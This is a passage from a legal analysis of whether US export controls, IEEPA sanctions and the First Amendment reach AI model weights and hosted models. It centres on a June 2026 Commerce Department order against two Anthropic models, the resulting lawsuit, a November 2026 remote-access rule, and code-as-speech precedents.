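ECRA has no such list of its own. Sanctions can cover every transaction with a country, so without an exemption they would stop trade in novels and newspapers. Export controls start from a list of sensitive items and already exclude published information. They are meant partly to restrict unpublished know-how, and a broad exemption for "information" could defeat that purpose.

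The Harvard Law Review essay accordingly describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. That is true of the regulations' wording, but the description omits 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), which bars officials from using ECRA to control an item that IEEPA's exemptions, including the Berman Amendment, protect. How much protection this adds is uncertain, because the amendment has an exception for exports controlled under the old Export Administration Act on national security grounds, or on foreign policy grounds that promote nonproliferation. ECRA repealed most of that act in 2018. The government can argue that the exception now covers equivalent controls under ECRA, while a developer can argue that it lapsed with the sections it cites. For a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the government would most obviously rely on nonproliferation.

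There is a reasonable argument that weights are informational materials, because they are a finished file and the amendment protects information in any format. The counterargument is that people value weights for what a computer does with them, while the listed examples are all things that people read, watch or listen to. Publishing the weights strengthens the case for protection. The Treasury's Iran sanctions rules, for instance, deny the exemption to exports of software that is subject to the EAR, and published software generally is not subject to them.

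Outputs look more like the listed examples, since many are text or pictures. But the Treasury reads the exemption as covering only materials that already exist, and a model generates its output after the customer asks. Developers could cite two 2020 rulings in which federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the restrictions indirectly regulated the videos and other materials that users exchanged. A company challenging the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has already invoked the amendment.

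### Federal policy since 2024

The government has so far chosen not to restrict open weights. NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and keep the option of limiting some later models, but it mostly did not address questions of legal authority. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked officials to prepare narrow export controls, for use if necessary, on open models with worrying biological abilities.

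The Trump administration has supported open models more explicitly. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised a supportive environment for open models. The plan also said these models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt American ones as a standard.

An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary system for the government to test advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials told companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that the system would exempt open models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the system covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. If that is right, an open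 model that was excellent at virology would be excluded both because it is open and because coverage depends on cyber capabilities, not biological ones.

The exemption for open models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the system to them, and Xinhua's sources said that a leap in capability could bring an open model under review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework and that its coverage remained unclear.

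Officials have been more hostile to Chinese open models. In August Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions were coming, in retaliation for Chinese developers' alleged use of American models' outputs to train their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. If the Treasury used IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading Chinese weights, the Berman Amendment would be a direct obstacle, because it protects imports as well as exports. The Treasury would have more freedom to block payments to the companies that make the weights.

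## Whether use of a hosted model is an export

The exclusion for published information gives little help to a company that runs a closed model, but the company's customers never receive a copy of the model. Until June 2026, few people had reason to ask whether a company exports anything when a foreigner uses its hosted model. That month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using two of its models.

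### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) first defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a weight file to London is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. Releasing controlled technology to an Indian engineer in California is a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border. BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees.

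A deemed export depends on a release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. BIS stressed the requirement that something be revealed when it adopted the definition. A visitor who glances at a machine has not necessarily learned how to build one. A foreign engineer with "theoretical or potential access" to a database has not received its contents, because potential access by definition reveals nothing. If somebody breaks into the database and copies a drawing, BIS holds the intruder, not the company that stored the drawing, responsible for the release.

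The EAR have matching terms for transfers outside the United States. Sending an item from France to Japan is a reexport, passing it to someone else within France is an in-country transfer, and revealing technology in France to a Japanese colleague is a deemed reexport.

These definitions give fairly clear results when someone obtains the file. If Anthropic copies its weights to a server in Ireland, it exports them, even if only its own staff can access the server. Letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open the weight file is probably a deemed export, as the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order accepts. But BIS did not write the definitions for people who use a model without ever seeing the file.

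### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, requiring a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

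Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both sides publicly discussed cyber capability, not biology. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a failure of Fable's safeguards serious enough that someone could obtain a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

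The US government had previously applied export controls to the chips that train models, but never to a model in commercial use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. The order also cut off close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access in the middle of its evaluation. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The article contrasts the order with the administration's willingness to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China.

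After two weeks of talks, Lutnick began to relax the requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to named organisations without a licence in a letter of 26 June. He wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic then restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

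Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports in the same terms he had used to impose it. He did not concede in either letter that use of a model falls outside export law, so the department remains free to rely on the same theory again.

### "Is informed" letters

BIS normally requires licences by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, usually in confidence, requiring a licence for certain transactions. The requirement starts at once, with no public proposal or comment period. BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received one in 2025.

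A letter can also cover an item that BIS has never put on its control list. The regulation behind the June order applies to any item subject to the EAR, and an American company's unpublished weights are subject to the EAR. The order could therefore apply even though BIS was not enforcing its control-list entry for weights.

The speed is useful in an emergency, and secrecy can give a company time to repair a fault before attackers hear of it. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from learning what standard BIS applied. A letter to Anthropic doesn't bind a competitor with an equally capable model, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

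Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, a competitor, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners after the administration asked it to limit the launch. HSF Kramer doubts that the administration's pre-release testing system is voluntary when a company that does not take part may suddenly face export controls. The executive order that created the system expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

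### The two authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one regulation and one statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to one of those countries' military-intelligence organisations. *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines both terms narrowly. The organisation must be an intelligence or reconnaissance arm of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The use must support such an organisation and involve developing, producing, operating or maintaining an item on the US lists of military goods.

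BIS can use this power against sales to friendly countries, because the regulation mentions diversion as well as direct use. A reseller in London, for example, might pass an item on to the GRU. However, the regulation speaks of "specific exports", and Lutnick's order covered all exports to all foreigners. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the choice of regulation odd for this reason, and points out that Lutnick did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis for the order and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

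The government could reasonably defend the order's breadth by pointing out that customers of an online service can lie about who and where they are, so a Russian officer could open an account in France. If Anthropic could not tell its customers apart, a narrower order might have failed. But the government would still need evidence that the models would help a military-intelligence organisation with a military item, and Lutnick offered none in the letter. Licences would not have been easy to get even for harmless customers, because BIS reviews all applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

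The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is in the part of ECRA on "emerging and foundational technologies". It suits the method Lutnick chose because Congress told the commerce secretary to control these technologies and gave "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control (text from Justia).

This power suits the facts less well, because the secretary may use it only for technology the government has already identified under subsection (a). The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* (2018) assigns that task to an interagency process, led by the president, that looks for technologies essential to national security. Officials must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. They must also include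 a notice and comment period. *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes this as an "ongoing, regular-order" process.

Officials almost certainly could not have completed all this for two models that had been on the market for three days. They might have identified advanced AI models as a class beforehand, but Lutnick has not pointed to any such finding. The House members asked him whether the department had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip those steps. Under the statute, interim controls are a way to control technology that officials have identified, so they cannot replace the identification, though the government might argue that they exist for urgent cases.

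### Whether a reply releases the model

Both authorities apply only to exports, reexports and transfers. If the order was otherwise valid, it stopped Anthropic from sending its weights abroad or showing them to foreign engineers. Rozenshtein considers weights the item best suited to export control, though he warns that such a limit could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the leading laboratories' engineers from working on their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule does not apply to them.

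Commerce can shut out customers as well only if answering a question counts as exporting the model. Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or release the two models but did not quite state this premise. Anthropic took the requirement to cover every foreign user. Commerce evidently did too, because on 26 June Lutnick wrote of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos.

If a Canadian in Toronto sends Fable a question about contract law, Anthropic has made an ordinary export only if it sent the model out of the United States. Assuming the company's servers are in the United States, the weights, architecture and source code stayed there, and only the reply crossed the border. If she is in California instead, nothing crossed a border, and Commerce has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code to her. She may learn a good deal about contracts from the reply, but almost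 nothing about the weights that produced it. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The 2016 definition supports that view, since she has used the item without learning how it works.

BIS has taken a similar approach to other remote services. A company that rents out computers over the internet keeps the machines. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this kind of cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. In its 2016 rule, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions. One requires Americans to get a licence before working on missile, biological weapons or chemical weapons projects in various countries. The other forbids servicing an item involved in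 an export violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) has since extended the agency's controls on US persons to cover specific activities connected with certain military-intelligence uses. A rule of this type applies to what the American company does, so BIS would not have to prove that anything had been exported. It would have been a sounder basis for forbidding Anthropic to serve the GRU, but a poor one for cutting off access worldwide.

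The comparison with cloud computing is imperfect because someone who rents a bare computer brings their own program, whereas a Fable user is given the ability that the government wants to keep from adversaries. An attacker who needs only a few good answers may find access almost as valuable as a copy of the model. This is a serious reason for Congress or BIS to write a rule about services, but it does not show that the existing rules on transferring items cover them.

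The treatment of object code also favours Anthropic, at least for users inside the United States. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. The user of a hosted model receives much less than a compiled program, so it would be strange to count that as a release. This argument doesn't cover the user in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. For her, the argument is simply that the model never left the United States.

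Commerce could argue for a broader meaning of "release" in court. Judges sometimes defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own unclear regulation, but they are more reluctant when the new reading contradicts one the agency has published, and BIS published a narrower reading in 2016. BIS could instead amend the regulation. The amendment would have to stay within ECRA, whose definition of an export likewise refers to transmitting an item abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person.

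### The reply from distillation

Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. In distillation, a rival company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, until the new model can do much of what the original does. Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, have extracted capabilities from its models this way. Commerce can argue that if enough replies can be used to make a usable copy, access to the replies amounts to access to the technology.

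The Harvard Law Review essay again draws an analogy to object code. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not turn a release of object code into a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not turn a reply into a release of a model. The distillation argument also has a factual problem. Distillation produces another model, with different weights, that imitates some of the original's behaviour, and it does not reveal the original weights.

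Commerce could avoid that difficulty by leaving the weights out of the argument. Technology includes information necessary to develop an item, and several million answers collected to train a rival model might be such information, whatever they reveal about the original. The answers may not be "necessary" if the rival could get similar material from another model, but the argument is plausible. It would support a licence requirement for accounts that extract answers in bulk, but would do little to justify shutting out a law firm's drafting software. Lutnick's order did not distinguish between the two.

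### Outputs and sanctions as alternative grounds

Rozenshtein suggests that a single reply might itself be controlled technology. The EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use those items can count as technology. If Fable gave such information to a user in Toronto, Anthropic would be transmitting it out of the United States, and Commerce would not have to show that anyone had released the model. The same reasoning could apply to replies containing controlled biological information.

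This theory applies to only some replies. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it added a note that information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. That excludes recipes, translations and most of what people ask a chatbot to write. Even for technical replies, the control list generally covers only the information "peculiarly responsible" for a listed item's performance. The theory therefore supports a control on particular content, and a company could comply by blocking that content.

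Lutnick's order named two models and did not target content. It mentioned neither individual replies nor any listed item that the replies might help someone make. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a reply does not exist until a user asks for it, so a ban on the whole service would again be a ban on potential access.

According to Rozenshtein, the government would have to defend such a ban as a precaution, arguing that if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block controlled replies, the only sure way to stop them was to block every reply. The ban's legality would then depend on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The reasoning also has no obvious limit, because no filter is perfect and any sufficiently capable model might produce a controlled reply for someone.

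The government could also have used sanctions under IEEPA. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the meaning of "release" would matter less. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order. The Berman Amendment limits it, the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter, and the existing emergency order on communications technology was designed for imports from foreign adversaries. The essay also questions whether Commerce can adopt the Treasury's broader approach to services, because the two departments act under different statutes.

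### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit and the limits on review

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue over the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and its programmers include Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked the federal court in Washington to set aside the order, describing the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case.

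The APA is the general statute on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. Legion's claim under it faces a serious obstacle because 50 U.S.C. § 4821, as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts functions under ECRA from most of the APA, with two small exceptions. The exemption removes the APA's duty to take comments on new rules, its right to sue, and its standards of review, including the one that lets a judge strike down an arbitrary decision. Commerce had similar protection from judicial review under the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to the National Academies.

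Section 4821 leaves some limits in place. It removes the APA's comment requirement but not ECRA's own, which is part of the process for identifying emerging technologies. It also doesn't mention lawsuits brought on grounds other than the APA. Courts have often heard constitutional claims, which would include a free-speech challenge, and claims that officials acted wholly outside their statutory powers, even when ordinary review was unavailable.

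Legion's claim that the order exceeded ECRA could proceed on the second ground, but such claims seldom succeed. The plaintiff has to show that officials clearly exceeded their powers, and a debatable reading of the statute is normally not enough. Legion's best argument would be that ECRA authorises controls on exports and that Anthropic was not exporting anything to a programmer who only read replies. Another would be that officials skipped the identification process, which Congress made a condition of using § 4817.

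There appears to be no reported ruling in the case. Lutnick lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and federal courts do not decide disputes that no longer have practical consequences. A defendant cannot always end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct. But the D.C. Circuit (2007), which hears appeals from the court where Legion sued, found U.S. Ordnance's suit against the State Department moot because there was no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions and no sign of continuing harm. It also vacated the lower court's opinion.

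Legion could answer that the order could easily be repeated, since Lutnick needs only to write another letter and has never given up the power he claimed. The government could reply that the order concerned one problem with one company's models, and that the two sides have resolved it. The government probably has the stronger position as long as Lutnick does not send a second letter. If it prevails, the next developer to receive a letter would have no judgment on whether use of a hosted model is an export, only the wording of the regulations and what BIS wrote about them in 2016.

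### Remote access in Congress and in the November 2026 rule

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use, because otherwise the House would not have needed the bill. The inference is fair but limited, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, and courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not finished passing. The bill was not yet law when Rozenshtein wrote in June. If it were enacted, the government would still have to make a particular model "controlled" before it could restrict remote use of that model.

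BIS's next step suggests that it was still working without this authority. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule on remote access to "chips and servers". The rule covers computing power rather than the use of AI models, despite what the title might suggest. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

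"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined total of any data centres networked to work as one. A data centre already providing this much computing power to such companies has 90 days to get a licence or risk future export restrictions.

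BIS thus controls remote computing through the sale and movement of chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy 1,000 H100s so that a Chinese company can train a model on them over the internet. The seller needs a licence because of that planned use. A Chinese engineer who sends Claude a question uses only a tiny amount of computing power, and the rule, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not make the question or the reply an export.

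A foreign data centre that runs models for Chinese companies on a very large scale is a harder case, since generating replies also takes computing power. BIS may have to clarify whether running the models counts as providing computing power "to or for" those companies. It is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

On 19 November the same rule formally removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights that BIS had left in the regulations without enforcing. BIS can no longer bring that control back simply by starting to enforce it. Without the entry, unpublished weights are ordinarily EAR99 regardless of how much computation went into training them. An "is informed" letter is now the fastest way for BIS to require a licence for a particular closed model.

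## Whether weights are speech

A developer that receives an "is informed" letter will struggle to challenge it under the export statutes but can still bring a constitutional claim. If the letter restricts only the weight file, a free-speech claim depends on whether the First Amendment applies to weights, a question lawyers call coverage. Coverage does not guarantee protection, because the government can sometimes justify restricting covered speech.

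No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The closest precedents are about computer code, and several began as disputes over export controls.

### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the 1990s, export rules required a licence to publish encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Rozenshtein recounts that the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued, and the district court agreed that source code is a form of expression, like mathematical or musical notation. It took the same view of object code.

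Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, reviews Bernstein's appeal and the two major cases that followed. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein two to one. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state their hypotheses precisely and to let colleagues check them, so a licence requirement risked censorship. It gave no opinion on object code, because the parties offered no evidence that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, but the dispute ended before they ruled, so *Bernstein* binds no court.

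The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to demonstrate how computers work, but the same licensing rules prevented him. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. Under this approach, a judge considers what the code can do only when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The court chose intermediate scrutiny for that step and sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules would pass. *Junger* remains binding in the Sixth Circuit, which runs from Michigan to Tennessee.

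*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley had posted its source code and object code online, and a copyright statute prohibited distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, reasoned that whether code is speech depends on who receives it. A programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but what a program conveys to its user sometimes is. Code that one programmer sends to another is speech, even as object code, because a trained person can get information from it. The court still ruled against Corley. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the statute because the statute targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not what a reader might learn from it. The decision remains binding in the Second Circuit.

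### Gun files

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes 3D-printed firearms, posted the design files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Within days, the State Department warned it that the files might be technical data under the ITAR. *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) reports that people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times before the organisation took them down. Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked the court to suspend the government's restriction during the case.

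In 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to temporarily block the State Department from restricting Defense Distributed's online publication of files for 3D-printed guns. The court relied only on the balance of harm and the public interest in national security, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the organisation publish, so the case ended without a ruling on that question.

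New Jersey then made it a crime to give unlicensed residents code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of its lawsuit. Judge Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. They have to consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Code that has no expressive purpose or use is outside the First Amendment.

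The court found that the complaint listed file types without explaining what the files contained or what ideas they conveyed. Defense Distributed had declined the trial judge's invitation to add these facts. The court did not hold that gun files are never speech.

Observers disagree about who benefits from the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting constitutional protection for their code. A law-journal comment, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), describes it as both a new test and a new obstacle. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit broke with 25 years of agreement among appeals courts. The petition cites a 2022 opinion in which the D.C. Circuit said those courts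 were unanimous that writing code is protected speech, although nobody had disputed the point in that case. It also reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five factors two weeks after the ruling.

The appeals courts that have decided whether code is speech agree that it can be, and that its function affects how far the government may regulate it. They differ on when function matters. If a state bans a program from the internet, a programmer challenging the ban in the Sixth Circuit has to show little more than that the program is source code, and the state must then defend the ban. In the Third Circuit, the programmer must first give facts showing that people use this code to communicate ideas. If he can't, the state wins without defending the ban under the First Amendment.

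This difference could decide a case about weights, because weights have an obvious function but no obvious expressive use. Even in the Sixth Circuit, a developer would have to persuade the court to extend *Junger* to weights, because the case was about source code.

### The argument against protecting weights

Rozenshtein's argument has four premises:

1. The First Amendment covers code when people use it to communicate ideas to one another.
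2. People cannot read weights.
3. Weights serve mainly to make a machine do something.
4. People do not generally use weights to exchange ideas.

He concludes that giving someone a file of weights is normally conduct, like handing over a machine part, and that there is no general First Amendment right to do it.

To show that people cannot read weights, Rozenshtein presents a toy model's source code alongside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python, a common programming language, can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot make sense of the numerical weights, and a real model has billions of them.

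He also compares weights to object code, and says that courts have wisely avoided repeating the *Bernstein* trial judge's view that object code is protected. The comparison is good, but the law on object code is less settled than he suggests. *Corley* treated object code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. Huang notes that a trial judge in a case about software for removing restrictions from e-books called object code "one additional translation of speech". Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit ruled against protecting object code in *Bernstein*, but that court expressed no opinion on the question.

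Weights have a weaker claim to be speech than object code in one respect, because object code translates a program that somebody wrote. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, emphasises that no person writes weights and adds that people have virtually no influence over what raw weights might communicate.

The three scholars also cite a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, under which a person must intend to convey "a particularized message" that viewers would probably understand. Raw weights plainly fail this test, but so would much abstract art and instrumental music. Defense Distributed's petition points out that the Supreme Court refused to require a narrow, articulable message in a 1995 case about a parade. The fact that people cannot read weights is therefore not enough alone to exclude them from protection,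 and the case against protection depends more on how people use them.

Paradis disputes the premise about function because he classes weights as data, not instructions. Defense Distributed argued similarly that its gun files were "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, but the Third Circuit did not consider this enough. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which consist of data but which courts have treated as technical tools, more like a compass than a book. If a court accepted that comparison for weights, the distinction between data and instructions would matter little. But the chart cases mostly concerned publishers' liability for accidents, and a government ban on publishing raises different concerns.

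One objection to the premise about use is that researchers learn a lot about a model by studying its weights. Orin Kerr, a law professor, answered a similar point in 2000 when he criticised *Junger*. The best way to explain a new padlock design might be to give someone a lock to take apart. The lock would then be an expressive means of exchanging ideas about itself, but so would every other object and act, including a bank robbery, which can teach people how to rob banks but which nobody considers speech.

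Krause adopted this reasoning and rejected *Junger*'s comparison with musical scores, because playing and composing music are always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. If Kerr is right, a developer would have to show that weights communicate something beyond what they teach people about the model.

### Weights as a record of language

Paradis argues that model weights are speech. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it largely uses algorithms to do so. Paradis argues that the developer of a language model similarly decides which texts to include in training and how much influence each should have. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.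 He questions the idea that speech loses its protection when it is encoded as numbers, and concludes that the weights are a compilation of speech and that laws aimed at them should face strict scrutiny.

One objection to treating weights as a compilation of training text is that the audience never receives the compilation. People who open a social media feed see the posts the company chose, but people who open a weight file see none of the training text and can usually recover only fragments of it by running the model. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that developers build general-purpose models to say almost anything, including things the developers don't know or believe. They note that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know little about.

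Paradis accepts that a model does not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does, but he sees no rule that makes this decisive. He is right that courts have protected music and images without requiring a message that can be put into words. But those courts were protecting things that people listen to or look at, and nobody uses a weight file that way.

Paradis's argument is stronger against some laws than others. A rule forbidding developers to train on MSNBC transcripts would interfere directly with an editorial choice. Even the three scholars who oppose him agree that a law against AI systems criticising the government would be unconstitutional. A rule about models that can help someone grow a dangerous pathogen is different because it applies regardless of the opinions in the training data.

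### Weights as information

Another argument relies on a single sentence from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Blackman (2020), one of Defense Distributed's lawyers, cites this in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* to argue that the First Amendment protects data, including gun files. Weights are information in any ordinary sense, so if the sentence is read literally, sharing them is speech.

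Krause gives two reasons for reading *Sorrell*'s sentence about information more narrowly. First, the decision did not depend on that sentence, since the Court went on to assume that the records were a "mere commodity". Second, the Court struck the law down because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disagreed with. Other appeals courts are free to disagree with Krause, and judges tend to take even the Supreme Court's passing remarks seriously. But read literally, the sentence would also cover the information in computer viruses, and Krause points out that laws against spreading viruses are not automatically unconstitutional. *Sorrell* would be more useful to a developer who could show that the government had restricted its weights because of the developer's opinions.

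The comparison with scientific data is narrower and more persuasive. The raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer means nothing to most readers either, yet a law against publishing it would look like an attack on science. Weights might qualify for similar protection because they summarise patterns in a large body of material. Rozenshtein acknowledges the resemblance but replies that people publish scientific data to describe the world, whereas they mostly use weights to run a model. He also treats the protection of scientific data as less than certain. The phrase he quotes, "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value", comes from obscenity law, where it prevents the government from banning such works as obscene.

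His reply allows for exceptions because it is about what people mostly do with weights. If a university published the weights of a small climate model so that others could check a paper's calculations, its main purpose would be to support a scientific claim. A company that releases a large chatbot for businesses to build on would find it harder to argue that this was its main purpose.

### What users need and what publishers mean

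Even if weights are not expressive, people may need them to speak or to receive speech. Rozenshtein does not think the First Amendment protects a video game's object code, but he argues that the government still could not ban the game, because a ban would prevent people from playing it. A ban on weights could similarly prevent people from using a model to write or learn.

Rozenshtein replies that most users do not need weights, because they reach a model through an online service. This is true of ordinary use, but a hosted model is not a complete substitute. The provider can see the questions, filter the answers or withdraw the service, and the government can cause a withdrawal within hours, as the June 2026 order showed. A journalist with confidential documents, or a researcher who wants to change how a model works, may have good reason to run it on her own machine. Salib, Bloomfield and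 Rozenshtein accept that tools for expression get some constitutional protection, though less than speech itself. On that view, a court would ask how much a restriction on weights limits what people can say and read, which would depend partly on which other models they could still download.

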